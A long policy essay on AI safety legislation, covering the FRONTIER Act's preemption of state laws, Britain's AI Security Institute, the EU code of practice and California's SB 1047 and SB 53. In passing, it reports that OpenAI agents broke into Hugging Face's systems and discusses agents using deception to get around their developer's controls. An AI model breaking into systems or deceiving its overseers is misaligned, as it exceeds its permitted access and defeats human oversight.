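Two people could agree completely about what the draft would do and about the value of the state laws, yet still disagree about the trade. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% would accept the trade even if the auditors accomplished very little. Someone who thinks it is 0.01% should reject the trade even if the rules worked perfectly, because removing the whole risk would save only 10 lives on average.

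To reflect Bullock's worry about future state laws, the estimated chance of catastrophe without the draft should also account for what states would do if Congress left them alone. Suppose the risk is now 1% and the draft would reduce it to 0.9%, saving 100 lives on average, well above the 40 needed. If states would otherwise have passed stronger safety laws that reduced the risk to 0.85%, the draft would instead leave the risk 0.05 percentage points higher. Then 50 more people would die on average, in addition to the loss of protections valued at 40 lives.

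The calculation becomes less useful if the catastrophe is human extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake, cutting the risk by one in 200 million would break even. Almost any bill presented as a safety measure could pass that test, because nobody can measure so small a change or show that a bill wouldn't produce it. People who value future generations would need an even smaller cut, so they especially should ask whether the safety rules would work at all and whether Congress could pass them without the preemption.

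### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It revises the draft's rules on frontier models, drops most of the rest and blocks far fewer state laws.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
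| How long the block lasts | Three years | No end date in the preemption section |
| Who needs an outside judgement of their precautions | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes, for the Secretary of Commerce |
| Who runs the system | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

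Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a simpler annual audit, which would check whether they follow their own plans but not whether those plans are any good.

The four state laws in the earlier table would be much more likely to survive under this bill. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the bill blocks disclosure rules only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The Texas bans and Colorado's notice don't concern any of the three blocked subjects. Idaho's law has the clearest protection, since the bill expressly lets states protect children from harm by AI systems. The bill would block the three laws on frontier safety, which its sponsors name as the clause's targets in their *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

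The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it doesn't define "new". If the word means duties that states create after the bill passes, the three existing laws might survive, contrary to the sponsors' stated aim. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, the laws might survive only in part.

It is also unclear how the clause would apply to smaller models. The clause refers to any "AI model", though the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A state might want to require outside audits of a model for designing viruses that was trained with far less computing power than the federal threshold. The developer would have no federal duties, but could argue in court that the state had no power to impose any.

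Large developers would have up to a year to publish their plans, but the preemption section does not delay the block on state laws until then. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, supported the bill but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

The largest addition is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on this ground. This process would replace improvised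 measures like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would also cover models used only internally, like the unreleased OpenAI system involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

In *What They're Saying*, Trahan's office reported praise for the new bill from several people who had criticised the draft. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth organisation that had campaigned for licensing, thought it meaningfully better than the draft. Leicht, who had recommended a much broader deal nine months earlier, considered it "worth going for". A sponsor's office picks favourable reactions, but Bullock's change of mind is informative because Bullock had already asked for a bill that blocked only the kinds of law it replaced, and the sponsors largely provided one.

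The consumer group Public Knowledge also went from opposing the June draft, because its preemption reached too far, to backing the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to *ICYMI*, a later release from Trahan's office. The June statements by Public Citizen, Demand Progress and ARI don't show what those groups think of the new bill. Much of what they said about discrimination, workers and children would no longer apply to it.

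Supporters have found weaknesses in the safety rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and still escape the strictest reviews if it had no revenue yet. The Under Secretary could raise the computing power threshold but not lower it, so the rules might not cover a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. A safety advocate who doubts the current Secretary's interest in AI safety might hesitate to trade state laws for that person's supervision.

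### From a ceiling to a floor

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. States could keep or pass frontier safety laws that protect people more than the federal one does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. By the end of November Trahan had not published the full text. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

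A floor would remove most of the reasons ethics and safety advocates gave for calling the June draft harmful, including Bullock's concern about future state laws. But it would also give companies much less of what they wanted from the bargain, because they would have to follow the federal rules and might still face stricter ones in California or New York. Broadband Breakfast describes the change as a setback for the industry's campaign for a single national standard.

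The change reflects a shift in political power. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Safety advocates may therefore have less need to offer preemption than they did in 2025. However, Democrats will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto what they pass. They may still have to offer Republicans some form of preemption to get a law before 2029.

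Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require companies to report incidents within three days instead of 15 but impose much smaller fines. A company could argue that the state law is weaker, while the state could argue that early warning matters more than the size of the fine.

In Utah, the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The White House called an earlier version "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act as introduced divided responsibility similarly, and would have blocked most of Fiefia's bill.

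## Which harms official safety bodies and codes cover

A government that sets up an AI safety institute or commissions a safety code has to decide which harms the institute or code will cover. Ethics advocates have argued that leaving out discrimination or the treatment of workers is harmful, because nobody then has the staff, the tests or the legal duty to deal with those harms. The British government dropped bias from the work of its AI institute in February 2025. A month later, a draft European code of practice made it optional for AI companies to assess discrimination.

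### Specialising and displacing

Leaving a harm out of a safety body's remit does no damage by itself. Air-accident investigators don't cover food poisoning, and nobody is worse off, because another agency does. A safety body displaces other oversight only if people would have been better protected without it. It might take staff or money that another regulator would have received, or other officials might wrongly assume that it is handling the harm. Companies might also cite its approval when someone accuses them of a harm it never examined.

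Suppose a government assigns ten of its AI testers to look for bias, then moves them to work on cyberattacks. If the equality regulator hires ten testers with the same access to the models, victims of discrimination lose nothing. If nobody replaces the ten, victims lose some protection. If the ten had never started testing for bias, the government has broken a promise but hasn't ended any testing.

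### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the letter, quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories objected to a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about the remote existential risks of frontier systems, whose developers wanted to shape the rules. They were more concerned about algorithms that fire people, lenders that judge applicants by their postcode, and discredited crime-prediction software.

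The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent 5.5 million workers, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. American and European union federations signed it, as did Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Kate Bell of the TUC said the government had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation.

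The government did invite some campaigners. *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, mentions "a very few selected representatives from civil society". Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, had said there was room for only 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That limit explains why the guest list was short, but not how the government chose whom to invite.

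Even if the summit was a missed opportunity, it would have left workers worse off only if it took the place of something better, such as a law on automated dismissal, because a two-day conference couldn't repeal any of their protections. The discussion was also broader than the letter's signatories had feared. According to Tech Policy Press, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked whether explicit deepfakes were not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner used them to threaten her. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* cites a Bloomberg report that people in the closed sessions mostly agreed on the need to address nearer-term harms.

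Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Bloomberg that people worried about existential risk "have to support those who are warning about immediate harms" because they need those people as allies in setting safety standards. Anyone who accepts this tactical argument should want an official definition of safety that includes immediate harms.

Sunak's new AI Safety Institute was at first meant to explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

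### Britain's institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

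Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little about bias. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the institute's remit had included AI's wider effects on society. So the government withdrew at least a commitment, though the announcement doesn't make clear whether anyone stopped testing models for bias.

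The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, immediately objected. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. He thought the change risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with them (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

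Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the technology department was dealing with bias in other ways. It had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination, and an AI assurance programme, meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. On paper, then, the institute was specialising and leaving bias to other programmes in the department.

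However, supporting new methods of reducing bias is different from checking the leading models for it. The institute, which has about 250 employees, tests those models (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Kyle didn't name another public body that would test them for bias. British employers who discriminate by using AI are still breaking the law, and the institute never had regulations to enforce, so the change didn't free any company from a legal duty. But victims of bias probably lost the chance that government experts would find a fault before it harmed them.

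The change threatened work on existential risk less. Kyle, citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said the country must not ignore this. A few months later, Bengio and other experts praised the renamed institute for recruiting from the leading AI companies and urged the EU to copy its methods. They were commenting on its hiring and did not endorse removing bias from its remit.

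Some observers thought the government was retreating from safety too. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the new name as part of a shift away from AI safety and towards American priorities. Shortly before the name change, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. In June, the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

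In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, raised a different concern, about the safety institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. The statement doesn't mention bias. Khlaaf warned that superficial security checks could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. If so, an official body could do harm through the work it does as well as through the work it leaves out.

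The institute's new remit covers some present harms as well as future ones. Abusers already use AI to make sexual images of children, and the institute gained a team to work on this at the same time as it gave up bias. The government chose harms that it could describe as matters of crime or national security.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both argued that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by use, such as hiring or policing, an approach poorly suited to general-purpose models. Some companies and governments wanted the law to exempt these models.

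In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief against leaving general-purpose AI models out of the EU's AI Act. The institute argued that these models had already caused harm and that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute was more concerned about what later models might do. The two groups could agree that the Act should cover these models because a developer that has to test and document its model can check for both racial bias and the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

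The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, does cover general-purpose models. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Those developers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, but the Act left the details to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. So the next dispute was about which risks the code would make them assess.

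### Four versions of the code

Independent experts chaired the drafting and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired one of the working groups. The main list of risks grew shorter with each draft:

| Version | Risks on the main list | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; discrimination | On the main list if large-scale and illegal |
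| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it, but may decide it is not systemic |

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) thought even the first draft was too narrow. CDT (2024) argued that covering only "large-scale" discrimination could lead companies to neglect small minorities, even though the core purpose of the right to non-discrimination is to protect minorities. It also objected to the word "illegal" because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI models.

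The third draft of the AI Code of Practice moved discrimination from the risks that companies had to treat as systemic to an optional list, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) explain in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of them took part in the drafting process, and the third had worked on the Act in the European Parliament. The optional list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. Torchio and Goodgeri write that the second draft made discrimination optional, but companies still had to treat it as a systemic risk in that draft, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

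The final text brought these risks partly back. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company identifies systemic risks in four steps:

1. It lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.
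2. It analyses each risk. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities at least as advanced as those of the best models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
3. It keeps the risks that it judges to be systemic.
4. It adds the four risks on the main list, whatever its analysis found.

A company develops scenarios and runs tests for every risk that remains, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that no further work is necessary, which it can't do for biological weapons. The final text still distinguishes between systemic risks in how a company identifies them, though not after that, although Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed it for no longer making the distinction. The examples include "economic security" and "concentration of power", but not working conditions or lost jobs.

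### How a short list could do harm

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025) called the draft's restriction on optional risks "not only unnecessary, but harmful". Companies were to select such a risk only if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities, and CDT thought this would encourage them to avoid looking at fundamental rights at all. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected, so they might never test for discrimination either. Businesses that built products on the model would then have to find any bias themselves, but the developer did not have to tell them much about the model's training data.

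This could be worse than having no code. Without one, regulators could have argued that the Act itself required companies to assess discrimination, since its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Under the third draft's preamble, gaps in the code would not release companies from their duties (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). But regulators would find it harder to fine a company that had followed the whole code.

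The drafters kept the list short because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. CDT replied that one of the Act's explanatory recitals gives harmful bias as an example of systemic risk, and that a model's reach can make a risk systemic. The politicians who had negotiated the Act also told the Commission that the drafters' reading was too narrow.

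The wording partly supports the drafters' reading, but it doesn't exclude every kind of discrimination. CDT cites research finding that larger models can be more biased against speakers of African American English, even though they process the dialect better. A bias that grows with model size could plausibly count as a systemic risk.

The drafters also wrote that other laws deal better with the optional risks. CDT examined each of those laws in turn:

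- **The rest of the AI Act** mostly regulates finished products. A product may fall outside its high-risk categories, and its maker usually can't change the underlying model.
- **The General Data Protection Regulation** covers personal data, but how it applies to AI models was still unsettled.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
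- **The Digital Markets Act** applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights.

This is CDT's best argument because it shows that the code could not leave discrimination to other laws. An employer in the EU may still be liable for using a biased hiring program, but no other law clearly required the developer of the underlying model to look for the bias.

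### Did safety advocates want a shorter list?

The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on risks from advanced AI, opposed the short list. In March 2025 they joined the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 in signing *Civil society’s urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). The signatories rejected the argument that the code should follow companies' existing safety frameworks, because only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse. Safety advocates and civil society groups both thought the drafters had conceded too much to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

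People who care mainly about catastrophes had their own reason to dislike the third draft. It also made it optional to consider major accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure, except where they fell under one of the four main risks.

The chairs of the safety chapter came closest to arguing for a short list of risks on safety grounds. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold. They wanted the Commission to state that the extra duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They presented this as the meaning of the Act and did not claim that testing for discrimination would hurt anyone.

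Their position would become a harm judgement if one added that tests for discrimination use up effort needed to prevent a catastrophe. This is unconvincing for the companies, because testing, monitoring and transparency take only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train such a model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out. It is more plausible for the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers and which the chairs considered badly short of staff. But the chairs' remedy was to hire more people, with 100 in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

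The company Hugging Face made the opposite argument about limited resources in *EU AI Act* (Hugging Face, 2024), its comments on the first draft. It warned that work on remote dangers would leave too few resources for better-documented risks. It described loss of control as "speculative" and wanted more attention to failures of AI in critical services. It also had a commercial interest in rules that small developers could follow. Its dismissal of loss of control has looked much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the break-in doesn't make discrimination any less common.

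The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the third draft much weaker than the first, but still "significant progress" overall. Even under the final text, a company could leave discrimination out of its assessment if nobody at the AI Office questions the company's reasons. Torchio and Goodgeri want the next review, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks.

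## How California redrafted a disputed safety bill

Like the drafters of Europe's code, California's legislature revised a proposal after critics objected. In August 2024 it passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that supporters of open models had called harmful, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which met many of the objections to the first bill, mostly by requiring much less.

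### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to:

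- write a safety plan before training began, publish it with trade secrets removed, and follow it;
- be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under their control;
- test the model before releasing it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

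The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, created a state Board of Frontier Models and started the planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that developers would be liable if they failed to foresee and block any harmful use of their models. The final text required "reasonable care". A court would judge this partly by comparing the developer's safety plan with those of its rivals. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* pointed out that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary liability law.

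### The objection from supporters of open models

On 8 August 2024 Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, wrote to Wiener that the bill would directly harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open-source technology. The letter, which Mozilla (2024) published, praised CalCompute but raised four objections:

- The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, without making clear what would be enough.
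- Developers can't control what people do with a general-purpose tool. The makers of a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it.
- A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would decide which models the law covered. Start-ups and universities might soon train models above the computing threshold.
- The definition of an open-source model left out models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

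By the time the bill passed three weeks later, legislators had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the Division and the disputed definition. In June, they had already narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control. They made some amendments in response to misreadings of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the claim that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use.

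The worry about universities was weak, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. State officials could change the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, the law would therefore have stopped covering some models.

Mozilla still objected. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) said the bill would make AI "less safe — not more" and complained that nothing required officials to update the thresholds as AI proved safe. The bill did require annual updates, though it didn't guarantee that the thresholds would rise. Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do and to "pursue alternatives", in effect asking for a veto without using the word.

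One serious difficulty remained, because a developer's tests had to consider what other people might later do to the model, including fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. The Assembly committee had doubted in June that a developer could guarantee the safety of models that others had fine-tuned. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The committee estimated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A company can't watch for such changes once it has published the model's weights.

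The sponsors replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked certain highly hazardous abilities. The bill would therefore have allowed most open releases but could have stopped the most dangerous ones. Its sponsors intended this, so better drafting could not have resolved the disagreement.

### Who took which side

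The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety. The supporters listed in June included the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and the state network of Indivisible, a progressive campaign group. Two civil liberties groups, EFF and Oakland Privacy, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. By September the sponsors also had backing from SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, and the food workers' union UFCW. Many of these groups work mainly on present harms, so the bill did not simply set ethics advocates against safety advocates.

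Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, and Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune that the bill's requirements were light because companies would assess their own risks. In a letter to state leaders, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

Both large companies and start-ups opposed the bill. Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 start-up founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Ethics advocates had made the same argument against licensing, but SB 1047 didn't require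 a licence.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) raised different objections from Mozilla's. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

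Mozilla feared that the bill would cover too many models, while Newsom complained that it covered too few, so a redraft that satisfied one would have strengthened the other's objection. Newsom's second point was closer to what ethics advocates usually say, but it is a reason to pass another law as well, since SB 1047 didn't prevent California from regulating hiring software.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open models, though twelve days earlier he had publicly worried about a "chilling effect" on the open-source community, as Covington & Burling report. That concern may have influenced his decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, answered the message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

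### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. The computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Li led the group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53. The table follows the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the bill in *SB 53* (2025).

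| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developers must publish and follow one, but the law sets no standard for it |
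| Unreasonably dangerous models | Developers could not release them | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
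| Public computing | Plans for CalCompute | Plans for CalCompute |

Two of the features that supporters promoted in SB 53, whistleblower protection and public computing, were already in SB 1047, and the new whistleblower protection covers fewer people. SB 53 did add a new requirement that companies regularly send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also lets members of the public report incidents.

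Much of the weakening happened in the summer of 2025. The committee's earlier analysis shows that in July the bill still required audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to set up. By September legislators had removed the audits and the protections for contractors, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

These concessions won over only part of the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

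Child-safety and privacy groups, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also supported SB 53 in a letter organised by Encode (2025). They compared advanced AI to social media, which companies had released before lawmakers understood the harm it could do to young people. They wrote that whistleblowers might have come forward years earlier if the law had protected them. SB 53 doesn't make companies assess risks to children, so these groups were supporting it more as a precedent than as a remedy for the harms they work on.

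SB 53 removes most of the basis for Mozilla's objection. It doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model's weights, and its cybersecurity requirement covers only unreleased weights. But it barely addresses Newsom's main objection because, like SB 1047, it concentrates on the largest models without regard to the setting in which people use them. Because of its revenue threshold, it could impose lighter duties on a small company with an extremely dangerous model than SB 1047 would have. Newsom had wanted rules based on evidence and could point to the experts' report, but the public could still gain a false sense of security from a law that only requires companies to describe their precautions.

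### What the redraft cost in safety

Bengio and Hinton had called the 2024 bill the bare minimum, and SB 53 requires much less. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties. Without audits, outsiders have little way to check whether a company follows its plan. xAI's vaguely worded plan shows how little the law requires.

The definition of an incident may matter even more. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is hurt as a result, and by then the thieves may have had the weights for months. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. SB 53 would require a report of a similar incident only if the agents had used deception to get around their own developer's controls and had materially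 increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but after SB 1047 was vetoed, California had no comparable law. Safety groups supported SB 53, so they evidently thought it better than nothing. By Mowshowitz's description of SB 1047, SB 53 also kept most of that bill's substance, since companies must have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Congress may still displace SB 53 with a federal law.

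### Utah combines two kinds of harm

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill covering both catastrophes and harm to children. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, would make large developers publish a public safety plan much like the one SB 53 requires. Those with at least a million monthly users and a chatbot that minors were likely to use would also have to publish a child protection plan. That plan would have to cover the risk of the chatbot encouraging self-harm or causing a child severe emotional distress.

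Both plans would have similar rules on disclosure, incident reports and fines, which could reach $3 million for repeat violations. HB 286 was also stricter than SB 53 because companies would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. Fiefia did not have to weaken the provisions on catastrophe to add child safety.

A Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously. On 12 February, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no reason except that it conflicted with the administration's AI agenda. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside days later and that it never received a final vote. Governor Spencer Cox called it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell Utah not to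 legislate.

The White House had seemed willing to tolerate state laws protecting children. According to Model Republic, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said of child safety, "We're not pushing back on that." Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reports that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbot safety was still advancing after HB 286 stalled. This suggests that the child protection plan might have done better in its own bill. The memo is too short to show whether the White House objected to the rules on catastrophe, but child-safety campaigners have some reason to hesitate before combining child protection with such rules again.

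### Do the two groups share an opponent?

The day before California's Assembly passed SB 1047, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that feuding between ethics and safety advocates was helping technology lobbyists. They proposed policies that each group could support for its own reasons: more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI's risks, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure by developers and clear rules on liability. Transformer also argues for an alliance, and says Meta encouraged the split when its Nick Clegg urged people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks".

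The fight over SB 1047 mostly supports this view, since unions and safety groups backed the bill and most of the organised opposition came from business. The cuts to SB 53 support it too, because lawmakers under industry pressure dropped policies that both groups could have used, such as independent audits. SB 53 keeps some disclosure and incident reporting, but the public will see only anonymised summaries of the incidents.

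But AI companies didn't always oppose bills as a group. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, according to *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. It therefore agreed with ethics advocates who wanted such labels. Anthropic backed SB 53. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* notes that AI companies didn't seem particularly worried about Utah's HB 286. The decisive opposition to that bill came from the White House. Mozilla opposed SB 1047 partly out of concern that a few large companies were coming to control AI.

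Some ethics researchers also doubt that safety advocates are independent of industry. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work with financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people Open Philanthropy funded would push for licensing, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". The concern about independence also applies to Arnold and Toner, because both worked at a Georgetown research centre that, according to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely.

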